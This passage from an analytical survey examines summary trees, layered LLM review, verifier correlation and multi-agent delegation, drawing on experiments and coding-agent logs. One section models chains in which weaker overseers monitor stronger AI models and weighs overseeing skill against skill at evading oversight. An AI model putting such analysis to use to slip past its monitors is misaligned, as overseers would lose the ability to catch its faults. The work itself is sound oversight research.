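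### Searching for what the summaries left out

Storing the leaf facts also reduces how many findings are lost as depth increases. In the earlier example, where each merge keeps 90% of findings, 66% were left after four levels. If a search of the stored facts recovers 80% of the findings missing from the root, 98% are available after one level and 93% after four. With the search, the three extra levels reduce the available findings by 5 percentage points instead of 24.

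MemForest's results fit this pattern. In the test of different root lengths, the system answered 19 of the 40 questions from the shortest root summaries alone. When it could also search the stored facts, it answered 27 with those summaries and at least 25 at every root length.

Luo, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *DTCRS*, found that summary trees helped with questions that draw on several parts of a document. The trees didn't help with yes-or-no questions or questions that a single passage answers, and sometimes did harm. The paper also states, citing earlier work, that minor fabrications in the summaries hardly affect the answers. This is plausible for *DTCRS*, which searches the original passages as well as the summaries, but it doesn't follow for a tree whose root reads only summaries.

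A request to summarise a whole period gives a search nothing specific to look for. MemForest's range-summary test used requests of this kind, and on full histories fact recall was 42% with the stored summaries and 18% with a single call. The tree did better here because it kept every call small, which outweighed the loss from the extra levels. After about three such requests, maintaining the summaries had also used fewer tokens than building them on request.

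Even so, the tree's answers left out 58% of the facts, though all of them were still in the store. A user could recover a missing fact by asking about it, but would have no reason to ask if they didn't know it existed. Someone who asks "What should we fix first?" likewise doesn't know to ask about the cracked weld. Keeping all 10,000 incident reports on file would bring the weld to their attention only if something prompted a search for it, such as an orphan check or a standing instruction to look for structural damage in every plant.

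## Models and experiments on layers of review

Every extra merging level gives a finding another chance to disappear. Levels that only check leave the work as it is, so every extra one gives a fault another chance to come to light. Suppose a check catches a fault with probability q and wrongly flags a correct item with probability f, and that a single flag is enough to reject an item. If L checks err independently, then

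chance that a fault escapes = (1 − q)^L

chance of flagging a correct item = 1 − (1 − f)^L

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, this gives:

| Checks | Faults missed | Correct items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |

If 200 of the 10,000 incident reports contain a mistake, one check finds 160 of them and wrongly flags 490 correct reports. Three checks together find 198 and wrongly flag about 1,400. The third check finds about six more mistakes and adds 442 false alarms.

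*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses reviews in which a claim must pass every check, and calculates how many checks keep both missed faults and false alarms within set limits. Sometimes no number of checks meets both limits. At the rates above, keeping missed faults below 1% takes at least three checks, but keeping false alarms below 10% allows at most two. If f were 3%, three checks would meet both limits.

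False alarms matter less if a model can redo the rejected work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive an exact law for the errors and retries in such a system in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. For example, suppose 90% of attempts are correct and every retry is independent. With one check, 2.3% of the accepted work is wrong and each item takes 1.14 attempts on average, compared with 0.1% and 1.29 attempts with three checks. With retries, false alarms require some extra computation, but no correct work is lost for good.

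### Faults that every reviewer misses

The formula for missed faults depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to every reviewer, and reviewers catch enough of the others to keep q at 0.8 overall. One check still misses 20% of faults, but two miss 11.1% and three miss 10.1%. Adding more levels can never bring the share of missed faults below 10%, while independent false alarms keep accumulating.

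A floor of this kind seems likely because models so often make the same mistakes, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found signs of one. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of them. Adding another session of that model raised the total to 64, while adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 between them.

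GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a stronger reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Where no session failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The counts are also rough, since a program matched findings to planted errors and single reviews by Claude found from 29 to 56 errors.

Confident mistakes may be especially hard for other models to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models cases in which the judging model Jev was confidently wrong. Their median verdict matched Jev's answer in 82 of 83 cases.

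Asking a model to review its own verdict doesn't help much. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), a second review by the same model worsened results for nearly every combination of model and prompt, though only very slightly for GPT-4o. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stacking model judges has limited value because they share biases and mostly check judgements for consistency rather than truth.

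Extra levels can't help detect omissions if the reviewers see only a summary. When a node leaves out the cracked weld, its summary can be identical to a summary of reports that never mentioned a weld, so q equals f for this fault. Three checks would flag the incomplete summary 14.3% of the time and would flag a complete one just as often.

A reviewer with access to the source can in principle detect omissions, but models are still bad at finding them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges that read the transcript of a medical consultation alongside an AI-written note. Each judge scored a flawed note and an otherwise identical sound one. Depending on the design, judges gave the flawed note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance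 would give 50%. Neither rewording the prompt nor taking votes solved the problem.

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note did help. With a single prompt for both steps, the model caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. A pipeline with separate calls caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, at roughly ten times the cost. Both methods failed when the fact missing from one part of the note was mentioned in another.

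*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are worse at detecting missing text when less of it is missing, which suggests they would struggle to notice that a summary of 10,000 reports had left out a single cracked weld. Models did much better when placeholders marked where text had been removed. A synthesis tree could do something similar by requiring a line for every report number, even if the line is only "nothing relevant". Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a different test, which changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely a model then finds the summary. The likelihood should drop more if the summary covers that fact, though someone still has to choose which facts to test.

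### Reviewers side by side or in sequence

If any reviewer can reject an item and the reviewers' errors are independent, three reviewers working in parallel catch as many faults as three working in sequence, in about a third of the time. A sequence can skip items that an earlier reviewer has rejected, but this saves few checks when most items are correct. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct items (f = 0.05), a correct item gets 2.85 checks on average instead of three.

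Separate reviews also leave the designer free to choose how many flags it takes to reject an item. For three independent reviewers with the same q and f as before:

| Flags needed | Faults missed | Correct items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

For the incident reports, requiring two flags would miss 21 of the 200 mistakes but reject only about 70 correct reports, down from 1,400. This seems better unless a missed mistake is very harmful.

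*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested a second review on the same 30 pieces of work. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 53% of the planted errors and raised 5.2 false alarms per piece. Adding a second reviewer that saw nothing from the first brought the totals to 62% and 9.7. Song presents this as an extra round, but it is effectively a test of two parallel reviewers, either of which can raise a flag. If the two had missed errors independently, together they would have found 78%, so their misses overlapped heavily. False alarms nearly doubled, but this may be partly because Song separated out duplicates only among the planted errors, so a false alarm that both reviewers raised probably counted twice.

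Showing the second reviewer questions and answers from the first round gave 61% and 8.5 false alarms. In a pilot, some of these reviewers started criticising the answers instead of the work.

The comparison changes when reviewers in a sequence have different jobs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives an example with one judge for factual accuracy, one for medication safety and one for clarity. If each is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong 39% of the time. If all three instead vote on the same question, the majority is wrong 6.1% of the time. (The review gives 5.7%, which leaves out the case where all three are wrong.)

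It may also be better to use the available compute on one careful reviewer than on several quick ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked mathematical solutions step by step. Letting OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9, while sampling several quick checks in parallel had little effect. The paper suggests that this kind of checking is inherently sequential because each step depends on the ones before it.

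Stopping a vote early is another way to save calls. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) found a stopping rule that always matched the majority decision of five calls but still needed 4.69 calls on average. In the paper's simulations, the gain from repeating a verifier fell from 0.11 to zero as errors went from independent to fully shared.

### Reviewing the reviews

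An upper level can also check the problems that the lower level reports instead of the work itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek graded mathematical proofs this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Several verifiers analyse each proof separately. When an analysis reports a problem, several further model calls check whether the problem is real, and the analysis counts only if a majority confirms it. A proof gets a low grade if enough confirmed analyses support that grade, and full marks if no reported problem is confirmed. Unclear cases go to human experts or are thrown out.

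Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one. If a flag from any one of three reviewers is enough, they catch 99.2% of faults, compared with 89.6% if at least two must flag the same fault. A second level that checks the single flags must confirm more than 90% of the real faults flagged to catch more than the two-flag rule does.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading, and spot checks found that its grades agreed well with expert judgement. When searching for proofs, the system stopped once a proof had passed all 64 checks. If each check independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, a correct proof would pass all 64 only 3.8% of the time. The proofs for the fully solved problems did pass all 64, so the verifier must have had a much lower false-alarm rate on those proofs, or its verdicts on any one proof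 must have been strongly correlated.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides the work similarly. One component proposes errors, and 16 votes are cast on whether each is real. Searching smaller and smaller parts of a solution caught more flawed solutions at first, but the gains then levelled off.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether reviewing keeps getting easier at higher levels. In their setup, a critique compares two answers and gives its own. A second-order critique also reads two critiques, and a third-order critique reads two second-order ones as well. Counting each answer or critique as one unit of effort, a third-order critique takes seven units in total. The next table compares it with majority votes of about the same total effort, all by people:

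| Method | English reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among answers | 57.0% | 85.9% |
| Vote among critiques | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Vote among second-order critiques | 63.0% | 91.2% |
| One third-order critique | 67.2% | 93.8% |

The deeper review won both times, but each test had only 64 questions, and its lead over the best vote was about two and a half questions in English and fewer than two in mathematics. When people reviewed critiques written by AI models, the third level lowered their accuracy in three of four comparisons.

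AI models did worse still when each critiqued its own answers and critiques, and in most cases they struggled to improve on the original answers. Qwen2.5 14B was nearly always right when both answers it read were right, and only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. When one was right and one wrong, it was right 55.5% of the time, barely better than picking one at random. If two independent answers are each right 60% of the time, these rates imply 62% accuracy after the critique, so a level like this one adds very little. Newer models may be better at settling disagreements.

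### When the overseer is the weaker model

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain in which each overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. One failure ruins the result, because the overseers above it can no longer be trusted. The chain's chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step, as it is for a finding that has to survive several merges. By contrast, a fault escapes repeated checks only if every check misses it.

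Engels and colleagues measure ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. Let A be the overseer's edge, meaning its lead over a model of the same general ability. If skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight both rise point for point with general ability, the paper's formula for n equal steps simplifies to

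chance of success = (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

More steps make each gap smaller but add more places to fail. For a gap of 1,000 points:

| Steps | No edge | Edge of 400 | Edge of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 13.0% | 72.1% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 21.0% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 25.3% | 85.6% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 19.5% | 83.8% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the overseer has no edge. A single step may still be best when the edge is small. For example, with a gap of 400 points and an edge of 100, one step succeeds 15% of the time and two steps 13%. As the edge becomes very large, the best number of steps for a gap of D points approaches D·ln 10/400, or about one step for every 174 points. The best number of steps also increases with the gap if overseeing skill rises faster with general ability than evasion skill does.

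To estimate realistic values, Engels and colleagues had language models play four oversight games. For a gap of 400 points, the best chains would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. The highest figure is close to chance, because an overseer guessing at random would win that game half the time. All of these figures are projections from single steps and assume that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely.

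### Central review against none

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with and without a reviewer at the top. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In the independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the central teams, a lead agent assigned the work and cross-checked the results before combining them.

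The best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and central teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' token use, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams gave wrong answers. Success rates differed far less, at 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% for central teams and 37.0% for independent ones. Central teams took 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent to reach about the same success rate. Error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other team properties.

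*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares these figures with a theoretical bound. If n agents each fail with probability p and any failure spoils the result, the team fails with probability at most n·p, so it can amplify errors at most n times. A lead agent that catches a share d of the errors lowers the limit to n·(1 − d). Kim and colleagues used at most four agents in their main experiments, so an amplification of 17.2 is impossible under this definition. The ratio between 17.2 and 4.4 would suggest that the lead agent catches about 74% of errors, but this estimate therefore has little meaning.

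The measured error rates are a better guide to what review adds. Teams that cross-checked their work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where structured numbers were easier to verify. Whether this led to more successes depended on the task. Teams with a lead agent that divided and reviewed the work did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but 50.3% worse on a planning game whose steps had to happen in order. Some of that difference must come from how the lead agent divided the work. No team had another reviewer above the lead agent.

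## Records from systems in use

The experiments above gave agents set tasks and varied how they divided the work. Logs show how often agents divide work in ordinary use. Rong He also used logs to estimate the two constants in the yield formula, C for the retention of a single input and δ for crowding.

### How crowding affects what an agent uses

The estimate of δ comes from 600 logs of a research agent answering questions from six public question sets. The agent runs a web search, gets about ten results, and then usually uses another tool to extract the text of one page. In the median log, the searches returned about 126 different pages, and the agent followed up on eight of them.

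Across the logs, the number of pages used grew as the 0.60 power of the number found, so four times as many results led to only 2.3 times as many pages used. That corresponds to δ = 0.40. But a hard question might make an agent both search more and read more, so Rong He also tracked 98,768 individual pages and compared those that arrived with similar numbers of extraction requests left but different numbers of results already in the context. With six to twelve requests left, the agent used 11.5% of pages that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 results, and 3.0% when it held more than 250. Over all such groups, δ is 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.38.

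The paper's figures show use falling steadily with crowding in all but two groups, although Rong He writes that it does so in every group. In those two, which had the most requests left, use rose again in the fullest contexts, in one case from 10.1% to 14.1%. Use may also decline overall because an agent that has already read a lot has less need for another page, so it may ignore pages that arrive late even if it can see them. Comparing pages with similar numbers of remaining requests accounts for how much the agent will go on to read, but not for how much it already knows.

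### What one search step can say about C

To estimate C, Rong He looked at 16,082 steps in which a search returned b results and the agent then wrote one turn. A result counted as carried forward if that turn named its address or distinctive words from its title. In 550 steps the search returned a single result, and the agent carried it forward 57.1% of the time, which gives C = 0.571. The next table compares other values of b with the power law:

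| Results returned (b) | Steps | Share carried forward | Power law, C = 0.571 and δ = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 364 | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 236 | 31% | 33% |
| 10 | 7,910 | 35% | 26% |
| about 28 | 404 | 39% | 18% |
| about 41 | 176 | 33% | 16% |

When there were five or more results, the agent named about a third of them, regardless of the number. Rong He concludes that agents lose information gradually as the context fills, not when the information arrives, and so takes δ from the whole logs. The formula therefore combines a C measured over one turn with a δ measured over a whole run. If a node kept a third of its inputs at any width, a second level would lose two thirds of the findings, compared with 43% under the formula.

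C probably understates retention, because a result that the agent didn't carry forward may have been irrelevant. Rong He acknowledges this but can't say how large the effect is. If 30% of the single results were useless, the agent carried forward 82% of the useful ones.

A search step also differs from a merge in a synthesis tree because a result that the agent doesn't mention in its next turn stays in its context, and the agent can return to it later. In the tree, a node receives only the outputs of the nodes below it. The research agent also hadn't been asked to summarise its results. When Chen and colleagues asked for summaries in the MemForest tests, a single call given up to about 16 facts kept at least 95% of them. Over four levels of ten-way merges, keeping 95% per merge would preserve 81% of findings, while the research agent's 35% would preserve 1.6%. The MemForest figure seems a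 much better guide for a tree of summaries, although it too comes from merging facts, not summaries.

Rong He also reports that when coding agents condense a full context, a median of 15.2% of the tokens remain, and calls this an upper bound on what a summary can contain. But this bound applies only to the length of the text, not to the number of findings. A 500-token report on a 20,000-token incident file is 2.5% as long and could still contain every finding that matters.

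### How often agents misunderstand a brief

Rong He estimates μ, the chance that a child agent understands its instructions, from MAST-Data, a public collection of logs from multi-agent systems running benchmarks. Each log has labels for 14 kinds of failure, and 1,012 of the logs have a usable count of handoffs between agents. The labels apply to whole runs, so the estimate has to work backwards to single briefs. If each brief goes wrong with probability q, independently of the others, then

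chance of at least one misunderstanding in h handoffs = 1 − (1 − q)^h

With q = 6.1%, 22% of runs with four handoffs would contain a misunderstanding. MetaGPT, one of the systems in the collection, nearly always has four handoffs, yet 63% of its runs contained one. Rong He therefore gives each system its own baseline failure rate and estimates q only from differences between runs of the same system. The result is μ = 0.939, or about one misunderstood brief in sixteen.

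Only two of the five systems varied enough in handoffs to inform this estimate, and only one of them, Magentic, showed a clear rise in failures with more handoffs. Even there, trouble in a run could be causing the extra handoffs, since a run that is going badly tends to last longer. Rong He points out this bias, and also that a child with a misunderstood brief often returns something useful. Both would make the true loss per brief smaller than the estimate.

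### When a second level pays for itself

Rong He applies these constants to logs of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The paper's formula for the best depth balances lost findings against the risk of a mistake in the root's context. If the chance of a mistake equals the rate at which the agents' tool calls fail, about 4.6%, the best depth is two levels for a median session and three for one at the 99th percentile. By this standard, 70.1% of the sessions should have used two or more levels, but only 7.8% did.

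Comparing trees at equal cost gives a more realistic figure. Across 6,567 sessions, total input tokens grew in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power 1.392. An agent that rereads a growing context should have an exponent near 2. Rong He attributes the lower exponent to *compaction*, in which an agent replaces most of its context with a summary.

Other records, apparently of the same sessions, make that explanation doubtful. Rong He's totals of 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls exactly match those of a public dataset from SyFI, a University of Washington research lab. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed its smaller first release and found compaction in only 9.7% of sessions.

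A fixed starting context could explain the exponent without any compaction. Suppose every session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, an illustrative figure, and adds 1,800 tokens per round, close to the average growth that Zhu and colleagues measured. A session of n rounds then reads about

20,000·n + 900·n² tokens

The first term grows in proportion to n, and the second grows with n squared. At 16 rounds, about the length of a median session in the first release, the total grows as n^1.42. In longer sessions without compaction, the exponent would be closer to 2.

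With the fitted exponent of 1.392, the crossover at which a two-level tree overtakes a flat agent for the same tokens is the 403 findings mentioned earlier. That figure depends heavily on the inputs:

| Cost exponent | Misunderstood briefs | Crossover | Sessions above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.392 (both products) | Included | 403 | 4.5% |
| 1.392 (both products) | Ignored | 246 | 6.9% |
| 1.337 (Codex) | Ignored | 477 | 3.9% |
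| 1.450 (Claude Code) | Ignored | 145 | 11.3% |

Across all the combinations Rong He tried, the share of sessions worth delegating ranges from 0.7% to 11.3%. The actual share of 7.8% falls within this range, but many other values would too, and Rong He claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in C. If C were 0.82, as in the example with useless search results, the crossover would fall from 403 findings to about 37, and a median Codex session, with 40 tool results, would be large enough to justify a second level. If C stayed at 0.571 but the formula for a fixed starting context replaced the fitted exponent, the crossover would be about 80 findings.

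A flat agent remains competitive for longer when the comparison is in dollars rather than tokens, because rereading costs less than Rong He's token counts imply. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for tokens cached from an earlier round. Zhu and colleagues found that cached tokens made up 95.7% of input but only 59.5% of estimated spending.

### Why most coding sessions stay flat

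Of the 7,244 coding sessions with at least one tool call, 563 started a subagent. About three quarters of the rounds that started any subagents started exactly one, and no subagent started another.

Rong He also tested whether agents delegate more as their contexts fill. Two simple comparisons give opposite results, both artifacts of how tool calls are counted. Sessions with more tool calls are more likely to include a subagent, but a subagent's own calls count towards the session's total, so delegating raises it. Counting only the calls before the first subagent reverses the result, because a session that delegates in its third round then has a very low count.

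A better analysis estimates the odds that the first delegation happens in each round, using only what came before. It covers 502,718 rounds and adjusts for how long the session has lasted. Doubling the text that tools have returned multiplies the odds of delegating by 0.969, a slight decrease. Delegation is most likely near the start of a session and becomes much less likely later.

The amount of text returned is an imperfect measure of how full an agent's context is, because it keeps rising after compaction has emptied the context. The two products also have different context limits. In the first release, the longest Claude contexts reached more than 900,000 tokens, while Codex contexts levelled off at about 231,000. The same amount of text could therefore force a Codex agent to compact but leave a Claude agent with plenty of room.

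Product settings explain some of the pattern. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks, and by default those subagents can't start others. If these rules applied during the sessions, the Codex logs mostly record what users asked for, and users are likely to ask at the start. Claude Code's subagents couldn't start others until version 2.1.172, according to the blog claudefa.st. So the lack of deeper trees in the logs doesn't show that agents or users tried them and found them worse.

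Claude Code can delegate without being asked, and there are also reasons for it to do so early in a task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a built-in subagent for exploring a codebase, which is often the first stage of a task. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends delegating when a task involves exploring at least ten files or has at least three independent pieces of work. Users can often tell whether a task meets either condition before the context fills.

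The users were also an unusual group. SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026) describes traces from 52 people, drawn from the lab's own daily research and development. Zhu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other organisations.

Logs like these can show how often people and agents delegate, when they do it and what it costs, but they are weak evidence about whether delegation helps. For example, among sessions with 40 to 160 tool results, 20.7% of those with compaction also used subagents, compared with 8.7% of those without. Compaction might encourage delegation, or difficult tasks might lead to both. The public dataset also omits message text, so we can't tell from it whether sessions with subagents produced better work. Testing this would require running the same tasks with and without subagents, preferably at the same cost.

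### A lead agent with a few researchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a mostly flat tree. A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents in parallel and combines their findings. If something is missing, it can start further rounds of subagents and merge their findings too. A separate agent adds citations at the end.

The lead agent's instructions base the number of subagents on the question's complexity. Finding a simple fact takes one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison takes two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than ten subagents. Anthropic added these rules after early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 subagents for a simple question.

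Anthropic chose this design mainly because each subagent can explore one part of the question in its own context and pass on only the most important points. The company also gives an example of a brief that was too vague, an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

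In an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. But Anthropic says multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about 4 times as many. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the 90.2% gain may come more from the extra tokens than from the tree. Anthropic compared the team with a single agent, not with teams of other widths or depths.

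The system also waits for every subagent in a batch to finish before it continues. Anthropic accepts this delay because it simplifies coordination. The company considers most coding tasks a poor fit for the design because they have fewer parts that agents can work on independently, which may be another reason so few of the coding sessions used subagents.

### Clio's tree of conversations

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, has a deeper tree. A model first summarizes each conversation in at most two sentences (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A clustering algorithm groups similar summaries, and a model names and describes each group. Further levels combine these groups into broader categories. In an example used to estimate costs, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 groups, which are combined into 100 and then 10.

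The descriptions of all the groups might not fit in one context window, so Clio divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40 and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Each call also includes the nearest groups outside the neighbourhood, to avoid splitting a topic at a boundary. Clio then removes duplicate categories, and the model assigns each group to the category that fits best. Finally, the model renames each category to match the groups assigned to it.

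The example run costs an estimated $48.81:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Summarising the conversations | $45.00 |
| Naming and describing the groups | $3.75 |
| Building the levels above | $0.06 |

The last figure looks too low. It allows 18 input tokens for each of the 1,000 groups, which isn't enough to read a name and a two-sentence description even once. But even if building the upper levels cost fifty times as much, it would add only $3. Most of the cost comes from the leaves, so changing the branching factor higher up would save very little.

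Clio works well for finding common topics. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it placed 94% in the right broad category. It would be poor at finding the cracked weld among the 10,000 incident reports. To describe a group, the model reads a random sample of 50 summaries from it, so in a group of 100 it would miss the weld half the time. Clio also discards groups with too few users or conversations to protect privacy. Even the first summaries sometimes leave things out, mostly when a long conversation covers several topics.

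Tamkin and colleagues tried other ways to build the hierarchy, including two standard families of clustering algorithm, and found that they gave worse results than having Claude do the grouping. That comparison supports letting a model choose the categories, but it doesn't test whether three levels are better than two or four.

### Limits in newer agent tools

Several current tools let the user or the lead agent choose the shape of the tree, within limits. By default, Codex allows six open agents at once and one level of subagents below the main session. OpenAI warns that allowing more levels can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, which use more tokens, take longer and put more load on the user's computer. OpenClaw, another agent system, allows each agent five active children by default and has an adjustable depth limit. Agents at the lowest permitted level do not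 have the tools to start others.

The limits of five and six apply to agents active or open at the same time. A parent can start another child when one finishes, so its branching factor over a whole task may be much higher. These limits mainly prevent runaway spending, and the two companies' guides don't present them as the result of tests on answer quality.

The stated reasons for using subagents mostly concern the parent agent's context. OpenAI warns that intermediate output can bury useful information there. Anthropic gives a similar reason and adds that a subagent can run on a cheaper model.

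Some tools don't use a strict tree. In Claude Code's agent teams, a lead session assigns work and combines the results, but its teammates can also message one another directly. Two agents reading related incident files could compare them before either wrote a summary, though each message would add to what both have to read.

Codex also has an experimental feature that processes large batches without a merging model. It starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, collects the answers in a fixed format and writes them to a new spreadsheet. If a worker stops without reporting a result, Codex marks that row with an error. For the incident reports, this would give the company 10,000 rows that ordinary code could count and sort. A model would still have to read some or all of those rows to decide what the company should fix first.
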